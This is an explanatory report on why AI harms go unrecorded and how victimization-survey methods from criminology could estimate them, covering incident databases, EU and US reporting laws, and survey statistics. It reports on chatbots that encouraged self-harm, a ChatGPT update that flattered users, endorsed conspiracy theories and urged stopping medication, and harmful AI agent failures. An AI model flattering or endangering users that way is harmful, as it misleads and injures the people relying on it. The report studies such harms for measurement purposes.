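# Estimating AI harms that never appear in deployment logs or incident reports

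## How AI harms enter records, and where they drop out

An AI harm is an injury, a loss or a violation of rights in which an AI system played a part. Sometimes the person harmed is the user, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm. Often it is somebody else, such as an employee who wires money to a fraudster after a video call with a fake finance director, or a pupil whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her. Governments, companies and researchers want to know how many people AI harms each year and whether the number is rising, but most available figures count only recorded cases.

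Criminologists have the same problem with police statistics, which omit offences that never reach the police. They call these missing offences the "dark figure" of crime. The AI equivalent is unrecorded harm, meaning harm that happened but is in no log, report or database. Estimating how much there is requires an estimate of prevalence, the share of a population that experienced a harm in a stated period. An example would be "two in every hundred adults lost money to a cloned voice last year". Knowing that a database gained forty voice-cloning cases last year would not give us the prevalence, because nobody knows how many cases occurred for each one recorded.

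### Three kinds of record

The largest records are deployment logs, in which a provider or operator records the requests an AI system received and what it did in response. These logs might contain a chatbot's transcripts, or the application data and scores from a system that ranks job applicants. Companies search them for problems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool for doing this, Anthropic's Clio, which sorts batches of conversations with the company's Claude models into clusters and labels each cluster so that staff can discover uses they had not thought to look for.

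A complete log can still contain no trace of a harm, because it stops at the system's output. It contains the request for a picture, and perhaps the picture, but no account from the girl depicted. It contains a polite message purporting to come from a bank, which looks like any other polite message, but nothing about the pensioner who answered it. When a hiring system wrongly gives an applicant a low score, the log records the score, but the entry looks the same as one for an applicant who deserved it.

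Some systems leave no provider log. Anyone can download an open model and run it on a private computer, where no company sees what it makes. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined reported cases of fake pornography made with "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Every tool they could identify was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Some of these tools run as commercial apps, whose operators may keep logs but have little reason to share them.

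The second kind of record is the incident database, a public collection of reported AI harms, mostly built from news coverage. Two are well known. The AI Incident Database, which grew out of work Sean McGregor began in 2018, takes submissions from volunteers, and human editors decide what to include. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, is automated and uses a language model to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report 1,460 incidents in the first database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the second.

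Part of that difference comes from method. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later may be counted as a second incident. General pieces about a trend also get through its filters. The AI Incident Database is tidier but depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received, mostly by passing on articles they happened to read.

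A single entry can also cover many victims. When the same researchers searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries. Six concerned individual people. The language model they used to read the entries produced a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms described. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

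A harm usually has to make the news before it reaches either database. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that only some of their coverage is ever submitted. He called all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". More than a third of the entries since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, so nobody can match them to a provider's log. The developer is unknown because coverage of a scam tends to name the platform that carried it and not the tool that made it.

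Reports required by law are the third kind. A company must tell a regulator about certain events, whether or not a journalist takes an interest. California has long required every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and to report the miles its cars drove each year. Such reports cover only the events specified by statute, and few AI harms fall under a statute like this.

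Several groups of people are therefore unlikely to appear in any record that could be counted. The subject of a fake image is recorded as an incident if newspapers report on her school. The target of a scam may complain to a bank or the police without knowing that AI wrote the message. If an employer's AI system scores a job applicant badly, the applicant gets a form letter. If the perpetrator ran the model privately, the only possible trace is on the victim's side.

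### The steps from harm to record

Mengesha and colleagues picture the path into a public database as a funnel. The harm has to be detectable; someone has to recognise it as an AI failure; a record has to exist and survive; the record has to reach someone who will report it; the database has to pick up the report; and the report has to fit the database's definitions. For the arithmetic, four steps after the harm itself are enough. Someone notices the harm. Someone attributes it to AI, attribution being the judgement, by a victim or an investigator, that AI played a part. Someone reports it. A database accepts the report. With H for the number of harms and R for the number of records,

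R = H × p(noticed) × p(attributed) × p(reported) × p(accepted)

where each p is the share of cases that get through a step, out of those that got as far as that step. The table follows 10,000 harms through the formula with invented rates, first with attribution at 30% and then with attribution at 60%.

| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left | Cases left with attribution at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
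| Harm happens | | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Someone notices it | 60% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 30% | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Someone reports it | 10% | 180 | 360 |
| A database accepts it | 50% | 90 | 180 |

Ninety records remain, or 0.9% of the harms, and 9,910 harms stay unrecorded. The reporting rate, the share of all harms that people report to a given body, is 1.8% in this example (180 out of 10,000). This is well below the 10% at the reporting step because most cases never reached that step.

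In the last column, the number of records doubles while the number of harms stays the same. Newspaper stories about voice cloning could cause this by prompting people who had blamed a strange call on an ordinary impostor to reconsider. Booth reports that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton attributes the rise partly to closer media scrutiny. Growing use of AI would also raise the count, even if each use became no more dangerous, because it increases exposure, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur.

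Dividing the number of records by the product of the rates gives the number of harms (90 / 0.009 = 10,000), but nobody knows the rates. Suppose each of the four figures above is only accurate to within a factor of two. If all four are too low, the true product could be as high as 1 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.12 (a share cannot exceed 1), and the 90 records would represent 750 harms. If all four are too high, the product could be as low as 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.00056, and the records would represent 160,000 harms. Moderate doubt about each rate therefore makes the highest estimate more than two hundred times the lowest.

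The rates also differ from one harm to another, and the differences multiply. Among the harms most likely to be recorded, Mengesha and colleagues put the case of a chatbot in the United States whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. At the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. It penalises residents of certain postcodes for years, no claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

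Suppose, again with invented figures, that fake images cause 2,000 harms and wrongful rejections by automated systems cause 8,000. The fake-image harms pass the four steps at 90%, 80%, 20% and 50%, which leaves 144 records. The rejections pass at 20%, 10%, 5% and 50%, which leaves four. A reader of the database would conclude that 97% of AI harms come from fake images, when 80% come from rejections. Collecting more records through the same channels would not correct these proportions.

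Companies are often better placed than victims to notice a failure and trace it to a system, but they have a reason not to report it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a claim for damages has to establish a harm, so a company that writes careful accounts of the harms its systems cause is preparing evidence for people who may sue it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the result. Many firms do keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These serve some of the same purposes as harm reports without using the word "harm", and they mostly stay inside the company.

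### Evidence on the gaps

Li and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, both curated by hand, and kept all 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers coded each incident for who was harmed, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. This was true of all but one incident in the largest category, harms to autonomy, which includes impersonation. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, more than any other cause.

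The result does not carry over directly to harms in general. Fake videos of well-known people are probably over-represented in the news because they are vivid and easy to understand, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, while people who use AI against the rules at work or university try to hide it. Harms that build up slowly have no single event to report. The result also depends on the kind of AI. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents, covering AI of every type, found that the great majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system. Still, any count based on users' transcripts or their complaints to the provider would miss most of the generative-AI victims who have already made the news, and there is no reason to expect it to find a larger share of those who have not.

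Children are an extreme case, since they seldom hold the account, accept the terms or file the complaint. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents involving minors: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Every incident reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a first-hand account from a child. In one case, in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used a commercial nudification app on ordinary photographs of girls at their school and shared the results in messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users could have protected them, and its log could have identified them only as faces in a picture.

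Sexualised depiction and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,331 incidents, about a third. Addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of what harms children most. A fake nude that circulates in a school has a date and a culprit, and it usually angers parents. A child's dependence on a chatbot companion grows in private over months, and there may never be a point at which anyone would think to report it. The collections also draw mainly on English-language sources, and the researchers did not code countries, so readers cannot tell from the figures where the affected children live.

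Neither of these studies could compare the records with what actually happened. Such a comparison is possible for self-driving cars in California, where companies must report collisions to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the incidents in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database showed between zero and four incidents a month, while the official reports ran as high as 22. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

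The researchers then ran the same classification rules on each series, to sort every month into one of six phases such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the improvement that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

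A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The labels matched in 13 of 85 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. A statistical test for abrupt changes gave a similar result. It found five in the official collision series, and only two of them appeared in the database.

Some of this disagreement reflects scope. The database includes a few incidents outside California and some that involved Tesla cars under human supervision. It also had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that the official series never entered. Kappa measures how well the database tracks rises and falls in the problem, not how many collisions are missing. The failure is still striking because self-driving cars are close to the best case for a news-based record. They are novel, they operate in public, and reporters follow them closely.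 People who knew the industry did better than the formula by reading the individual reports. Abraham and colleagues could identify turning points this way, including the arrival of Waymo's cars in 2016, Cruise's deployment in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023, but they could not get a number of harms from this kind of reading.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Mandatory reports made that comparison possible, but as of December 2026 such reports cover very little of AI, and less than lawmakers had planned a year earlier.

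| Law | Who must report | What | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Postponed in effect to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | In force |
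| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU reporting duty for general-purpose models applies to the most powerful of the models that underlie chatbots. Obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act a year later, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU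 AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Article 73's reporting duty for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, would have covered many more ordinary harms. On 27 July an amending regulation came into force, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the obligations of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the postponed provisions as those that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Article 73 depends on that framework, so until those dates there appears to be no duty under it to report, for example, that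 an automated system wrongly rejected an applicant.

From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban may reduce the number of such images, but it does not require anyone to count the people shown in them.

The California and New York laws, as Mengesha and colleagues summarise them, apply to a few frontier developers (the companies building the most advanced models) and to events on the scale of a catastrophe, a security breach or a loss of control over a model. Neither law requires public disclosure. In the EU, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and reports go to separate authorities that have no mandate to combine or publish them. Researchers outside government may therefore be unable to use even the cases that companies report.

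Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, do count China, citing a 2023 regulation that requires generative AI providers to open a channel for user complaints and report illegal content to the government. That rule targets content, so it is a poor fit for harms such as a wrongful rejection or a phone call that uses a cloned voice. In the United States, a bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and open a path to federal reporting. McGregor, writing a week after the bill's introduction in June 2026, expected a hard political fight over its terms and thresholds.

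### Opening reporting to the public

If companies will not report harms and the law mostly does not make them, the people affected could report them instead. Dai and colleagues propose a standing mechanism through which members of the public would report their experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator, which could be the company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body, would pool the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. The proposal is modeled on the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. As of 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

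The case for a proper reporting channel is that it can find problems nobody was looking for. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of the new version flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem, and the company withdrew the change about a week later. The examples were funny or alarming and spread fast. Reddit users also described relatives who had developed what the posters called spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Many of these accounts described troubles that had gone on for weeks, but they drew no comparable response. With a proper channel, complaints would be dealt with even if they were not striking enough to spread.

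Evidence from other fields also suggests that new kinds of reporter bring in new cases. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also identified some. In American aviation, air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, and add detail to another 7% that reached the authorities by other routes. AI harms involve developers, the businesses that deploy their models, users and bystanders, each of whom sees a different part, so collecting reports from more of these groups could bring a larger gain.

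Even with more reports, their number would not measure the amount of harm, because people file a report only if they notice the harm, suspect AI, know of the channel and decide that reporting is worth the trouble. A channel raises the share of cases that pass the reporting step by an unknown amount that varies from group to group. If a well-advertised hotline raised that share from 10% to 30% in the example above, records would rise from 90 to 270 with no change in harm. Dai and colleagues list who reports, and why, among the open research questions. A channel open only to a system's users would leave out non-users, as the logs do, and even one open to everybody would miss job applicants who don't know that software made the decision.

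Analysts of vaccine safety reports look for a particular problem that turns up after a particular vaccine more often than expected, and treat the excess as a reason to investigate. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination in individual patients, and later analysis of the reports helped to show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. This method needs an expected frequency for comparison, and most AI harms don't have one.

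Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that NASA says reports to its voluntary, confidential system for aviation staff cannot be used to estimate how often events occur. The paper's own catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) shows how much the measured share of harmful cases depends on who reports them. Of 336 cases in which a generative system had acted, 24% involved harm to someone, and most of the rest were demonstrations by security researchers. Leaving out the ten websites that had supplied the most cases raised the share to 40%, because it removed the reports of a few prolific researchers.

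## How victimization surveys measured unrecorded crime

Criminologists estimate unrecorded crime through victimization surveys. Interviewers ask a random sample of the population what crimes they experienced over a stated period, including any they told nobody about at the time. The share of the sample who were victims gives an estimate of prevalence in the whole population that does not depend on police reports.

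### The first surveys

Until the 1960s the main national figures on American crime were the FBI's Uniform Crime Reports, which count offences known to the police. *The National Crime Survey* (Lehnen and Skogan, 1981) describes widespread concern that these figures misrepresented the amount of crime and the mix of types. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson set up a presidential commission on crime, which paid researchers to ask people about crimes they had experienced.

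The largest of the resulting studies was a national survey of about 10,000 households, which the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago conducted in 1966. One adult answered for everyone in the home. Ennis (1967), in *Criminal Victimization in the United States*, reported that nobody had told the police about nearly half of the crimes people described. The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice (1967) compared the survey's results with police figures for crimes against individuals, leaving out crimes against businesses.

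| Crime | Survey, per 100,000 people | Police, per 100,000 people | Survey divided by police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible rape | 42.5 | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| Burglary | 949.1 | 299.6 | 3.2 |
| Theft of $50 or more | 606.5 | 267.4 | 2.3 |
| Aggravated assault | 218.3 | 106.6 | 2.0 |
| Robbery | 94.0 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Vehicle theft | 206.2 | 226.0 | 0.9 |

The exception is vehicle theft, for which the two sources nearly agreed. Owners usually had to report a stolen car before they could claim on their insurance. The order of the crimes from most to least common was also almost the same in both sources, with only vehicle theft and aggravated assault swapped. Police figures in 1966 were therefore fairly reliable for ranking crimes by frequency, but not for estimating how often each occurred.

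A second study covered a much smaller area. For their *Report on a Pilot Study in the District of Columbia on Victimization* (1967), Biderman, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 511 adults in three Washington police precincts. They found three to ten times as many crimes as the police had recorded, depending on the offence.

Victims' failure to report crimes cannot fully explain these ratios. If victims told the police about half of all crimes, police records should have contained roughly half the burglaries in the survey, but they contained less than a third. Some of the shortfall may have occurred because officers did not write up every complaint, and some because people told the survey about burglaries that happened before the year in question. The survey also relied on one person to answer for a whole household, and a father may not know that somebody robbed his son. Critics of the 1966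 survey raised this last point, and the designers of its successor spent several years on such problems before collecting national figures.

### How the American survey works

The government first sent its new survey to 72,000 households in 1972 (Office of Justice Programs, *1972 National Crime Survey*, 2020). The survey, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey, has run ever since. The Census Bureau conducts the interviews for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Department of Justice. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) describes the procedure.

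To select people for the survey, statisticians sample large metropolitan areas, counties and groups of counties, and then addresses within each. Interviewers try to speak to everyone aged 12 or over who lives at those addresses. In a typical year they reach about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. Because the sample comes from addresses, a person's chance of selection does not depend on whether they have ever contacted the police.

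The interviewer then reads out short screening questions that describe events, mostly without legal terms. In one, the interviewer asks whether anyone has attacked or threatened the respondent, lists examples such as a knife, a baseball bat, a frying pan, a thrown bottle, or grabbing and choking, and ends by saying, "Please mention it even if you are not certain it was a crime." Other questions mention places, such as home, work or school, and types of offender, such as relatives and casual acquaintances. People who would say no if asked whether they had been assaulted may remember being shoved by a brother-in-law when asked about relatives.

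Respondents who answer yes to any of these questions go on to a second form, the crime incident report. It records when and where the event happened, what the offender did, any injuries and losses, and who the offender was, if the victim knows. Analysts use these answers to classify the crime, so the respondent never has to. The form also lets them count incidents, victimizations and victims separately, which people often confuse. If a man robs two people together, that is one incident and two victimizations. If he robs one of them again later that year, there have been two incidents and three victimizations, but still only two victims. Prevalence is based on the number of victims. In 2024 Tapp and Coen estimated 6.67 million violent victimizations against 4.15 million people, or 1.45% of the population aged 12 and over.

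Respondents report crimes from the previous six months, not counting the month of the interview. People sometimes describe an older event as if it had happened within this period, an error known as telescoping. To limit it, interviewers return to each home every six months for three and a half years, for a total of seven interviews. In the return visits, called bounded interviews, the previous interview marks the start of the new period. If a woman reports a burglary in her January interview and again in July, the interviewer can recognise it and avoid counting it twice.

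Bounding doesn't work for a household's first interview, because there is no earlier interview to check it against. The same problem arises when a new family moves into a home already in the sample. The survey's managers originally left first interviews out of the published estimates. In the late 2000s they began to include them, with a statistical correction for events mistakenly counted even though they happened before the period the survey asked about.

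Repeated victimization needs its own counting rule because someone whose partner hits them most weeks cannot describe each occasion separately. For such a series, the interviewer takes details of the most recent event and asks how many there were, and the estimate includes up to ten. Counting the series as one event would badly understate violence in the home, but without a cap, a single respondent who answered "two hundred" could shift the national figure. In 2024, such series made up 4.0% of violent victimizations.

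### How much victims tell the police

The incident report also includes a question on whether the police found out. A yes covers reports by witnesses, relatives or school staff as well as by the victim, and cases where officers were already at the scene. Tapp and Coen give these reporting rates:

| Crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% |
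| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| All property crime | 30% | 30% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |

Sixty years after the first national survey, car theft is still the crime that victims are most likely to report, and most other thefts go unreported. Reporting also varies with the victim's age. In 2024, the police learned of 58% of violent victimizations of people aged 65 and over, but only 22% for people aged 12 to 17.

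The reporting rates for all violent crime and all property crime hardly changed between the two years, while those for rape and robbery changed a great deal. Both of the large changes are statistically significant, but victims are unlikely to have changed their habits so much in twelve months. Few respondents in any year describe either crime, and the 2024 rates come from half the usual sample because the other half received a new questionnaire. Scaling up police figures for rape would mean multiplying them by 2.2 using the 2023 rate, but by 4.2 using the 2024 rate.

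Victims who do not report a crime often think it too trivial or too personal, or believe that the police could not or would not do anything. Others fear reprisals or do not want to get the offender into trouble. An earlier analysis of the survey covered violent crimes from 2006 to 2010. In 34% of unreported cases, the main reason was that the victim had dealt with the crime another way, for example by telling a manager or a teacher. In 18% it was that the victim thought the crime was not important enough, and in 16% that the victim expected no help from the police.

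### Testing memory against police files

The survey depends on people remembering what happened to them and being willing to describe it to a stranger. Its designers tested this in Washington, Baltimore and San Jose in 1970 and 1971 with reverse record checks, in which they sent interviewers to people whose names came from police files. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Surveys* (1987), the aims included choosing the best recall period and measuring how far people misdated events.

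A 1972 report from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' predecessor describes the San Jose check. Researchers drew 620 victims from police reports of five types of crime, spread evenly over the months of 1970. In January 1971, Census Bureau interviewers tried to find all of them and ask about crimes during 1970. The interviewers were also conducting an ordinary survey of the same county with the same questionnaires, and did not know that these names came from the police. They interviewed 394 of the 620. Most of the others had moved or could not be found.

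| Crime in police file | Victims interviewed | Mentioned the crime | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 104 | 94 | 90% |
| Theft | 84 | 68 | 81% |
| Robbery | 80 | 61 | 76% |
| Rape | 45 | 30 | 67% |
| Assault | 81 | 39 | 48% |
| All five | 394 | 292 | 74% |

About a quarter of the victims did not tell the interviewer about a crime that they or someone else had reported to the police within the past year. For violent crimes, the rate depended heavily on the offender. Victims mentioned 75% of attacks by strangers, 58% of attacks by people they knew, and 22% of attacks by relatives. The figure for relatives comes from only 18 cases, all of them assaults, but rape shows a similar pattern, with victims mentioning 84% of attacks by strangers and 54% of attacks by men they knew. Forgetting is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Many of these victims probably remembered the crime but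 chose not to talk about it, or did not think the interviewer was asking about violence by a relative. People answering a survey about AI could be similarly reluctant when, for example, the person who made a fake nude of them is a classmate or a former boyfriend.

Victims remembered the date of a crime less reliably than the crime itself. They named the correct month in 67% of cases when the crime had happened in the month before the interview, in about 55% when it was two or three months old, and in about a third when it was older. Another 27 people described the crime but could not name a month.

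Partly because of these results, the designers chose a recall period of six months rather than twelve. People placed a crime in the correct half of the year more often when it was recent (67% of cases from the last six months, 53% of those from the six months before), and six-month interviews produce results sooner. Asking about twelve months seemed to miss no more crimes and would have been cheaper, because each interview would have covered twice as much time and picked up more of these rare events. The designers accepted that the shorter period would require about twice as many interviews for the same precision.

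The San Jose check was an easy test in one respect, because everyone in it had been through a police report. That probably helps people remember an event, and it suggests that somebody thought the event serious. Victims who told nobody may well have mentioned fewer of their experiences, but researchers could not run the same test on them because no list of them exists. The check also could not measure telescoping into the year, because every crime in the sample had happened in 1970. Silence and forgetting make a survey's total too low and telescoping makes it too high, but researchers cannot assume that these errors cancel out.

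### What a questionnaire leaves out

Respondents mostly describe the events that a questionnaire brings to mind, so changing the questions changes the total. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics measured this effect by splitting its 2024 sample at random. Half the households answered the questionnaire in use since 1992, and half answered a redesigned one. Both halves came from the same population in the same year, so any difference beyond chance must come from the questionnaire and the way it was used.

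The old version produced a rate of 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports a rate of 28.7 with the new version, which is 23% higher. The difference of 5.4 is a little more than twice its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The gap was larger for property crime, with 97.6 victimizations per 1,000 households in the old version and 138.0 in the new one. Part of that increase comes from including vandalism in the new total. Without vandalism, the new rate is about 128, still 31% above the old one.

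Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the gap between the old and new questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that victims tend not to report. The new questionnaire found about 60% more rape and sexual assault, 3.2 per 1,000 compared with 2.0. The old incident form did not ask whether the victim had been unable to consent, for example because of drink or drugs, so it probably missed some of these cases. The robbery rate was 2.2 per 1,000 on both versions. Vehicle theft is an exception, because victims report most of it but the new questionnaire still found 41% more. In general, though, a survey with weak questions seems most likely to miss the crimes that victims don't report to the police.

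The crime survey for England and Wales began in 1982 and was designed around burglary, theft, vandalism and assault. For more than thirty years its main estimate excluded fraud and computer misuse, which includes viruses and unauthorised access to personal information, even as shopping, banking and much of ordinary life moved online. Over this period the estimate fell from a peak of about 19 million incidents in 1995 to under 7 million by 2015.

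In October 2015 interviewers began to ask about fraud and computer misuse. Like the American screening questions, the new questions described events, such as someone using your bank details without permission or tricking you out of money, and left the classification for later. For the year to September 2016, the Office for National Statistics estimated 6.2 million incidents of the kinds already covered, 3.6 million frauds and 2.0 million cases of computer misuse. The total of 11.8 million was almost double what the old questions would have produced, but the difference came from the added questions rather than from a rise in crime.

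Burglary and car theft did fall earlier, and adding fraud to the count does not change that. But nobody can reconstruct how fraud grew while the measured total was falling, because the same questions were not asked in 1995 or 2005. Fraud is the most common type of crime against individuals in England and Wales, yet the main measure of crime excluded it until a decade before the year to March 2025. In that year, it accounted for 4.2 million of the 9.4 million incidents in the survey's headline figure.

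### Whether police counts and surveys measure the same thing

Some criminologists object to subtracting police figures from survey figures and calling the remainder hidden crime. Police record a crime when an officer judges that an event met a legal definition, whereas survey estimates rely on respondents' accounts, which no one has investigated. The two also cover different people. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) explains that the American survey leaves out children under 12, homeless people, tourists, and people in prisons or nursing homes, while police statistics include crimes against all of them. The survey also leaves out murder victims, since they cannot be interviewed.

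When victimization surveys were new, *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) described two camps in a debate about crime statistics. "Realists" thought that there was a true quantity of crime and that statistics should capture as much of it as possible. "Institutionalists" thought that an event only becomes a crime when an institution such as the police or a court treats it as one. On the institutionalist view, a survey finds many unpleasant events but no hidden crimes. Biderman and Reiss did not side wholly with either camp. They thought it was more useful to ask which events each method tends to pick up, because every method captures some events and misses others.

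The objection is a good reason not to subtract one total from the other without adjustment. It matters less for the reporting rate, which comes entirely from the survey. The same respondents describe both reported and unreported events, and analysts classify both by the same rules. If 25% of the thefts they describe reached the police, then 75% did not, whatever definition of theft the police use. The rate is still uncertain because it measures whether victims believe the police were told, and officers may have recorded nothing.

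There is also evidence that surveys and police records mostly describe the same events when victims report crimes to both police and interviewers. In San Jose, analysts working from the interviews gave the crime the same label as the police in 84% of the cases that victims mentioned, and in 97% of the burglaries. They agreed less on losses. The typical loss that victims described was higher than the loss in the police file, by about 40% for burglaries and thefts of $50 or more and by about 80% for robberies. The 1966 figures are further evidence of agreement, because the survey and police figures were close for vehicle theft, the one crime that nearly everybody reported.

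According to Asher, the American survey and the FBI's figures have mostly moved together over longer periods. In *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, Lauritsen and Lopez (2025) recommend consulting both before concluding that crime has changed. If police figures rise while the survey stays flat, for instance, victims may have become more willing to report crimes.

### From a sample to a population

To turn interviews into a national estimate, statisticians give each respondent a weight, which is the number of people in the population whom that respondent represents. It starts as one divided by the person's chance of selection. Someone with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in the sample stands for 5,000 people. Statisticians then raise the weights of groups that answered less often than others and adjust them so that the totals for age, sex and other characteristics match the census. The estimated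 number of victims is the sum of the victims' weights:

T = Σ wᵢyᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of respondent i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person was a victim and 0 if not. Dividing T by the sum of the weights gives the prevalence.

Suppose a survey of 10,000 people in a country of 50 million finds 20 victims of some harm. If every respondent has the same weight, each represents 5,000 people, so the estimate is 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 victims. The prevalence, p, is 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%.

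A different random sample would have found a different number of victims, perhaps 15 or 26. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. For a simple random sample of n people it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.002 × 0.998 / 10,000) = 0.00045

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. Here the margin is 1.96 × 0.00045 = 0.00088, or about 44,000 people, so the interval runs from about 56,000 to 144,000. The top of this range is more than two and a half times the bottom, even though a survey of 10,000 people is large by the standards of opinion polling.

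Real surveys are usually less precise than this formula suggests. People in the same household or neighbourhood tend to have similar experiences, so a second interview on the same street adds less information than one across the country. Unequal weights also add uncertainty because they make the result depend more on a few respondents. The design effect is the factor by which these features multiply the variance, which is the square of the standard error. A design effect of 2 multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 2, which widens the interval in the example to between 38,000 and 162,000.

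The American survey is too complicated for the simple formula. Its statisticians recalculate each estimate with 160 alternative sets of weights, each giving some parts of the sample more influence and others less, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the results. In 2024 the violent crime rate was 23.3 per 1,000 with a standard error of 1.52, which gives a 95% interval from 20.3 to 26.3.

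With rare harms, precision depends mostly on how many victims the survey finds. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of that number. With twenty victims, the margin is 44%. Reducing it to 10% requires finding about 384 victims, which at a prevalence of 0.2% means interviewing about 192,000 people. This is one reason the American crime survey is so big, and why nobody runs a survey of that size for every new kind of harm.

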